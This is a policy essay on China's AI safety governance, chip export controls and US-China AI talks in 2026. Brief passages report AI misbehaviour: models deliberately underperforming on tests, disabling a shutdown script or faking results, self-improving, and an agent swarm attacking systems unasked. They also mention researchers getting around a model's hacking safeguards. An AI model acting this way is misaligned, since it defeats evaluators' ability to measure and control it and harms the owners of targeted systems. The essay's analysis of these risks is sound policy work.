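Chinese labs have paid more attention to safety recently. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot was curbing the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that a DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". By December Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thought that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

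### A two-week delay

Z.ai provided the clearest example of a Chinese lab holding back a dangerous model. On 14 August 2026 the company announced that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, with help from vetted security partners.

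This meets the definition of restraint, since a company slowed a release because of what the model could do. But Z.ai gave up little by the delay. It had been releasing a main model slightly more often than every ten weeks, so two weeks was about a fifth of its usual interval. The announcement was also advertising, since Z.ai used it to tell customers that the model was nearly as good at hacking as the best American ones.

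OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models best at breaking into computers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this permanent restriction with Z.ai's, which lasts two weeks. The delay may give security teams time to fix some of the flaws the model can find, but Z.ai cannot control the model afterwards.

Z.ai made this decision itself, and the accounts of it do not mention an order from officials. None of the state interventions described so far was a response to a dangerous model. Officials broke up the Manus takeover, kept Nvidia processors out of the country, and may have delayed DeepSeek by encouraging it to use Huawei chips, but they had other reasons. They could have used the filing process to hold back a dangerous model without anyone outside knowing, but a secret delay would do little to deter other labs.

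### What the rules leave out

Chinese labs do not need the state's approval to start a large training run. No domestic rule limits how capable a model may become, and the thresholds in the draft export rules apply only when technology leaves the country. China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has called for. Its standards allow labs to hire outside assessors and envisage researchers testing open models.

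Ethics review is the nearest thing to a check before training. Since December 2023, Chinese organisations have needed an ethics committee's approval before starting certain kinds of sensitive research. In April 2026, MIIT and other agencies issued measures that apply this system to AI, and reviewers are supposed to consider whether people can control the technology. A strict committee could refuse a dangerous project, but a large lab can have its own committee, whose members would be judging work their employer badly wants to do.

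The filing rules don't cover labs' internal work on self-improving AI, though TC260 warned in September that models had begun to improve themselves. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea".

### Adding a danger test to the filing system

Some of these gaps would be easy to close in the written rules. TC260 could add a test of hacking or weapons knowledge to the chatbot standard, and provincial offices could ask for the results when a lab next sought approval. If the leadership wanted a test for dangerous capabilities before public launch, it could probably have one within months. The humanlike AI rules took effect about three months after the CAC released them, and export registration began the day it was announced.

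Writing a good test would take longer. Assessors can judge a chatbot's political answers by reading them, but a model's failure to break into a computer may only mean that the tester gave up too soon. If a model succeeds with probability q on each independent attempt, the chance that k attempts reveal the ability is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, ten attempts would reveal the ability only about 18% of the time, while 200 would reveal it about 98% of the time. A criminal can leave the model running until it succeeds, but a lab that wants approval has a reason to stop after ten attempts. The model might also do worse on purpose, as some have done according to framework 3.0.

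Officials would therefore need testers of their own. In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. But according to another paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the association's main function was to represent China internationally, so it could not simply take over the testing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has more relevant experience and could probably train other testers, but it would have to keep up with new models from dozens of companies.

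Even a good test would come after training. It might discourage a lab from building a model it couldn't launch, but limiting what labs train for their own use would still require a rule that they report large training runs and a way to find unreported ones.

### Political security and human survival

Sceptics doubt that Beijing would use such powers against dangerous AI, because they think its safety language is mostly about protecting the Party. Much in the binding rules supports this view. Filing began with services that could sway public opinion, and the chatbot standard focuses mostly on political content. Chen's article treats AI largely as a weapon of China's enemies. Even framework 3.0 lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips.

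This explanation fits the newer warnings less well. A model that disables its shutdown script or fakes a bad test result has no obvious connection with dissent, and TC260 could have left these examples out without weakening censorship. The Party also doesn't need to talk about human extinction to justify controlling the internet, since it has done so for decades without that argument.

Concern about control may also be politically motivated and still be real. A party that tolerates no rival organisation has good reason to fear an AI system that nobody can switch off. If its leaders believed such a system was close, their wish to stay in power would give them a reason to restrain the labs.

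Chinese officials probably do not think dangerous AI is close. The think tank that tested coding models gave loss of control over artificial general intelligence medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. According to Thorbecke, Xu suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". If officials reason the same way, they will wait for clearer danger at home, which will give labs more time to build the systems that cause it.

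Hacking may be an exception because the danger is already visible. A model that can break into computers threatens the Party's own networks as much as anyone else's, so officials don't have to believe in an intelligence explosion to want limits on such models. Chen has called AI hacking a serious risk to critical infrastructure, the draft export rules specifically cover AI that writes malicious code, and Z.ai has shown that a lab can delay a release over hacking concerns without losing much. If Beijing ever limits what models may do domestically, it will probably start with hacking.

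## Rivalry with the United States and what Beijing wants from AI

How willing Beijing is to limit its labs depends partly on what it expects to get from them. If Chinese leaders think that superhuman AI is a few years away and that the first country to build it will dominate the others, they will see a slowdown as very dangerous. If they mainly want more productive factories and their own chip industry, they would lose much less by limiting the largest training runs.

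### Two readings of China's plans

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards the same goal. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out soon afterwards that the commission's report gave almost no evidence for this.

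Chinese documents offer somewhat better evidence of what Beijing wants. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and several cities published plans to support it. The Jamestown Foundation interprets the phrase in such plans as artificial general intelligence. But it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that can both write an email and plan a holiday, so the cities may only be promising to support the kind of system Alibaba has already built.

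Company leaders have been clearer about their goals. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal, and DeepSeek has aimed to build artificial general intelligence since 2023. But officials can finance a company without sharing its founder's beliefs.

Later American warnings mostly concern what China could do. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee in December 2025 that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most important controllable factor in whether the Communist Party could close the gap (Chhabra (2025)). In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead and should not make it easier for the Party to catch up. Both warnings may be right about the danger of a Chinese lead, but a country can catch up without making superintelligence its priority.

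Several researchers instead think Beijing cares more about using AI widely and depending less on foreigners. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain more from spreading a general technology through their economies than from inventing it first. The AI Plus plan, which sets adoption targets for 2027 and 2030, suggests that Chinese officials agree. Kyle Chan and colleagues at RAND describe in *Full Stack* (2025) how the state supports every layer of the industry, from chips to applications. Matt Sheehan also stresses practical uses. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that the evidence for a Chinese state race to superintelligence is weak and that American talk of a race could help start one.

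Xi's instructions fit this second reading. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he stressed self-reliance and practical applications. That October, the Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and other core technologies, while their main promise on AI was to carry out AI Plus.

Beijing's decision to leave about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong is stronger evidence of its priorities than speeches and plans, because it deprived Chinese labs of a great deal of computing power. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for the H200 because it was trying to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that expected superintelligence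 by 2028 would have had a strong reason to let those chips in.

The choice makes more sense for leaders who are thinking about the 2030s and want Chinese factories to have customers in the meantime than for leaders in a desperate race. Officials' security concerns about Nvidia's products could also explain it, as could the labs' ability to rent American chips in foreign data centres. But a state in a desperate race would probably have accepted the security risk and used both Nvidia's products and the rented chips.

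China's leaders may be changing their minds about superhuman AI. The November article in *Qiushi* about an intelligence explosion suggests that people close to the leadership now take it seriously, which could lead Beijing to restrain the labs or to hurry them. 2027 will be a good test, because the United States has now made it much harder for Chinese labs to rent chips abroad. If Beijing still keeps H200s out while its labs fall behind, it probably isn't racing for superintelligence. If it suddenly approves all 600,000 H200s, that would be evidence that it is.

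### How far American limits slow the labs

The American rule on foreign data centres, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for arrangements that would give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. A week later, Reuters reported what people familiar with two labs expected, in a story The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

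Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next main model. One source partly blamed better American safeguards against distillation. The lab still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source said the new rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad.

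These estimates come from unnamed people, and labs that want Beijing to approve more imports have a reason to sound worried. But Moonshot is preparing to sell shares and gains nothing from telling investors that its next model will be late. The Business Times also reports that the hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. One would expect such a drop if Chinese customers were leaving, although other things could have caused it.

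The labs are also finding ways to manage with less computing power. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. If that holds up, better design will make up for part of the lost computing power, and the labs will be set back less than the delays suggest.

The gap in computing power is large at the level of single sites as well as countries. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If both sites were equally efficient, a training run that took 30 days at Colossus 2 would take

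30 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 430 days

at Horinger.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. The table shows how many times larger the American total would be under two policies.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
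|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent computing power through large American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Restrict rentals, stop smuggling and withdraw H200 licences | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group thinks the outcome will most likely fall between the two, because Washington will not fully commit to either policy. Under the strict policy, fast growth in Chinese chipmaking would cut the gap in 2030 from 17 times to 5 times. This helps explain why Beijing might turn away good chips today. Refusing them hurts its labs in 2027, when Chinese factories can't yet replace Nvidia, but could benefit Beijing by 2030 if the guaranteed demand helps those factories grow.

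American chip limits are likely to delay Chinese models by months, much longer than the two weeks Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for safety reasons. But a lab short of chips may spend less of its computing power on safety tests so that it can finish the next model, and its government may become more reluctant to add further burdens. Scott Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) describes Beijing as tightening its control over AI when it feels technologically strong and loosening it when it worries about growth or about falling behind. If this is right, the chip limits slow the labs but also make Chinese restraint less likely. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports that experts expect the limits to give Beijing more reason to develop its own advanced chips, which would eventually weaken the limits.

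### Why Mythos pushes Beijing in two directions

Anthropic's Mythos model gave Chinese officials a more immediate reason for concern. It can find previously unknown security flaws and write working programs to exploit them. American organisations that run critical infrastructure can use Mythos to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Their Chinese counterparts run some of the same software but can't use Mythos, because Anthropic has barred companies in China, and foreign companies with majority Chinese owners, from its models since September 2025.

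State security minister Chen Yixin's warning about AI-assisted hacking fits this fear. An official who shared the fear might want strict limits everywhere on models capable of such hacking, but might also want a Chinese equivalent of Mythos as soon as possible, if only to find vulnerabilities in Chinese networks before others do.

The second response has a precedent. In May 2017 a program from the London lab DeepMind beat Ke Jie, the world's best Go player, in China. The State Council published its national AI plan two months later. Officials had been drafting the plan before the match, so the defeat didn't cause it, but many people in the Chinese industry remember the defeat as a shock that made the government take AI seriously. A successful cyberattack that used an American model against a Chinese bank or power grid would probably have a much stronger effect.

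### An offer to slow down and a plan to stay ahead

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His two main reasons were that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, and that during an incident at OpenAI a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Under his plan, labs would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe.

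The plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with nearly the same access as employees. Companies and governments in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

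In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He predicted that these measures, if carried out well, would significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI. Its editorial also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. The paper's news report, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), counted 12 mentions of China in the essay. It quoted the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who said it was contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to restrict its development.

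The Foreign Ministry was milder, saying that all parties should work together on AI (Castillo and Chan 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised fearmongering and confrontation (Anadolu Ajansı, *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*).

The Chinese complaint has some basis. The German technology site The Decoder had already written that an earlier Amodei essay contained "Cold War logic in AI clothing" (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). Amodei's answer is that an authoritarian state with the most powerful AI could be as dangerous as an accident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he again called for both coordination with China and strict export controls. He also proposed legal speed limits to keep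 AI from improving itself without human involvement. Rhodium Group's explanation for combining these policies is that if AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too.

To Beijing, a mutual halt in AI development looks like a request to accept second place. Governments sometimes sign such deals. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced it would leave the treaty. If American computing power were 12 times China's when both sides stopped, Beijing would be accepting a much worse ratio than Tokyo did.

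The Chinese reaction is weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept a slowdown on equal terms, because no one in a position to offer such terms has done so. On 14 September, President Trump dismissed calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese officials could easily have made a counter-offer, such as a joint limit on the largest training runs, but apparently didn't.

### What the 2026 talks produced

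Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI was on the agenda each time.

| Meeting | Result on AI | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to start a dialogue between the two governments | Dates and topics |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious incidents | Which incidents to report, and in how much detail |
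| Shenzhen, November | Agreement that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI | How either side could check |

After the first meeting, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Experts abroad were less hopeful. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang described the summit as "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. The September talks were the first between the two governments on AI since Trump returned to office, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times reported that some Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead.

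Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the September incident channel. A Chinese lab that lost control of an agent for an afternoon might not tell its own regulator, let alone expect the regulator to notify Washington. Some people nevertheless compare the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

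Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The exchange could help Chinese regulators, who lack good tests for dangerous abilities. It could also be awkward, because a detailed test for hacking skills gives some idea of how to train a model to have them.

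The military agreement is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Its scope is uncertain, since Bessent described it once as covering any military decision and once as covering major actions. He also said that it had nothing to do with competition. That is probably why both leaders could accept it, since keeping military commanders in charge of attacks does not require any lab to give up a training run.

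Nothing else the talks produced limits how powerful a model either country may build. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. In Shenzhen, Xi repeated that AI should stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi's position was easier to take because Trump had already ruled out the kind of agreement that would have tested it.

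### One decision for every lab

People who see AI as a contest between governments often assume that China's central authority would make a deal easier if a future American president offered equal terms. Washington could then negotiate with one leadership instead of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and dozens of others.

A simple calculation shows why this could help. Suppose that there are six leading labs and that each one decides independently whether to slow down, with a probability of 0.5. The chance that all six slow down is

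0.5^6 ≈ 0.016,

or less than 2%. If one government makes the decision for all of them, with the same probability of 0.5, the chance rises to 50%. This matters because a single lab that carries on could cause the disaster that the others were trying to avoid.

The chance that all six race also rises from less than 2% to 50%. Central authority makes the labs act alike without making them cautious. The government could also make racing more dangerous by giving one lab the other labs' chips, data and best engineers. One lab with 600,000 chips can train a larger model than any of six labs with 100,000 each could in the same time.

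Officials could speed up all the labs within weeks by telling customs officers to let the chips in Hong Kong through. They wouldn't need a new law or an agreement with the companies.

The calculation also assumes that the labs obey, which is doubtful for work inside their data centres. Two labs allegedly sent Chinese police data to an American company without the internet regulator noticing. Beijing could therefore sign an agreement in good faith and unknowingly break it because one of its labs had hidden a training run. An American intelligence analyst who discovered the run would struggle to tell whether the Chinese government had cheated or been fooled.

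### What outsiders could check

An agreement between governments needs a way for each side to check that the other is complying. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, have proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research. They make verification central to the plan because the two governments don't trust each other.

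Suppose that Washington thinks there is a probability v that China is secretly breaking the agreement, and that inspections would reveal a violation with probability d. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability of a hidden violation becomes

v(1 − d) / [v(1 − d) + (1 − v)].

Suppose American officials see a 30% chance that China is cheating. If an inspection has a 90% chance of detecting cheating, a clean result lowers their estimate to about 4%. If it has only a 20% chance, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 26%, which is little reassurance. Officials who thought that losing the race would be a catastrophe might then start cheating too.

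Beijing's authority over its labs raises the chance of detecting a violation, d, only if Beijing also lets foreigners see what the labs are doing. It could lower d, since a government that controls the labs, the police and the newspapers can hide a violation better than a company acting alone. Large data centres are hard to conceal from satellites, but a photograph of a building doesn't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. Finding that out would require records from the chips or people like the evaluators in Amodei's plan. A Chinese leadership that restricts where its researchers can travel would find it hard to let Americans work beside them.

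American chip limits may also make this harder. When a Chinese lab trains a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the data centre's owner, the Malaysian government and American officials all have some chance of finding out. If the new rule pushes the same work to Huawei's chips in Inner Mongolia, foreigners will see less of it. A licence that let Chinese labs rent chips abroad in return for reporting what they trained would give Washington more information, though it would also give the labs more computing power.

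Both sides face this problem. Chinese officials would want to know what OpenAI and Anthropic were doing inside their data centres, and neither company would welcome Chinese inspectors. Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators could show how such access works before anyone has to try it with a foreign government.

### Washington's order to Anthropic

In June 2026 Washington did something very like stopping one of its AI labs, a power usually attributed to Beijing but not to Washington.

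On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order applied everywhere, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Press reports traced the order to an American company, which had told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

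Two weeks later the department allowed Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. On the same day another American developer said it was releasing its new models to a small group first, at the government's request. Anthropic's shutdown was temporary, but the government had taken two of the world's most capable models away from their customers because of what the models could do. Beijing is not known to have done this to a Chinese lab.

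Like Chinese regulation, the order controlled who could use finished models but did not stop development. Anthropic's American staff could go on training the next model. The order also shows that how quickly a government acts depends more on the circumstances than on the type of government. The department acted by sending a letter to one company, without a new law or public consultation, much as a Chinese ministry might.

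The order's legal basis was shakier than it would probably have been in China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the department had told companies in three earlier opinions that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't clearly have that power already. A Fable customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. Chinese companies can sue government agencies too, but Chinese courts answer to the Party, so a lab would have little hope of defeating an order that the leadership wanted.

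### A difference of kind or of degree?

The American and Chinese systems for controlling AI releases have become more alike. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the American government test their models (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). In August the White House shared its framework for vetting models before release only with selected companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Unpublished guidance like this is common in China. Li's *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (2026) describes both governments as tightening control over the most advanced AI.

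American oversight is still mostly voluntary. In September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. China's filing rules are binding, but they mainly concern political content, so the two countries differ less in how they handle dangerous abilities than they appear to. Both governments rely heavily on labs' voluntary choices, and both can intervene suddenly when alarmed.

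The difference between the two countries is fundamental when someone wants to resist. Anthropic's chief executive can publish essays criticising the pace of the whole industry, and its customers can sue the government. A Chinese founder who did the same would risk the treatment Jack Ma received after a single speech. Beijing can also bar researchers and their families from leaving the country, and it need not publish a rule to do so. These powers give Beijing a much stronger hold over labs once it has decided what it wants, but they also leave fewer people able to warn the leadership about a bad decision.

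Openness would also matter in an agreement. In November 2026, according to reports summarised by Rhodium Group, leaks revealed that the Commerce Department had paused an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers with American computing power, after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the department. Within weeks, the department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. If a Chinese ministry quietly stopped investigating a lab that was breaking an agreement with the United States, Chinese journalists would be unlikely to publish the story, so Washington would have to find out some other way.
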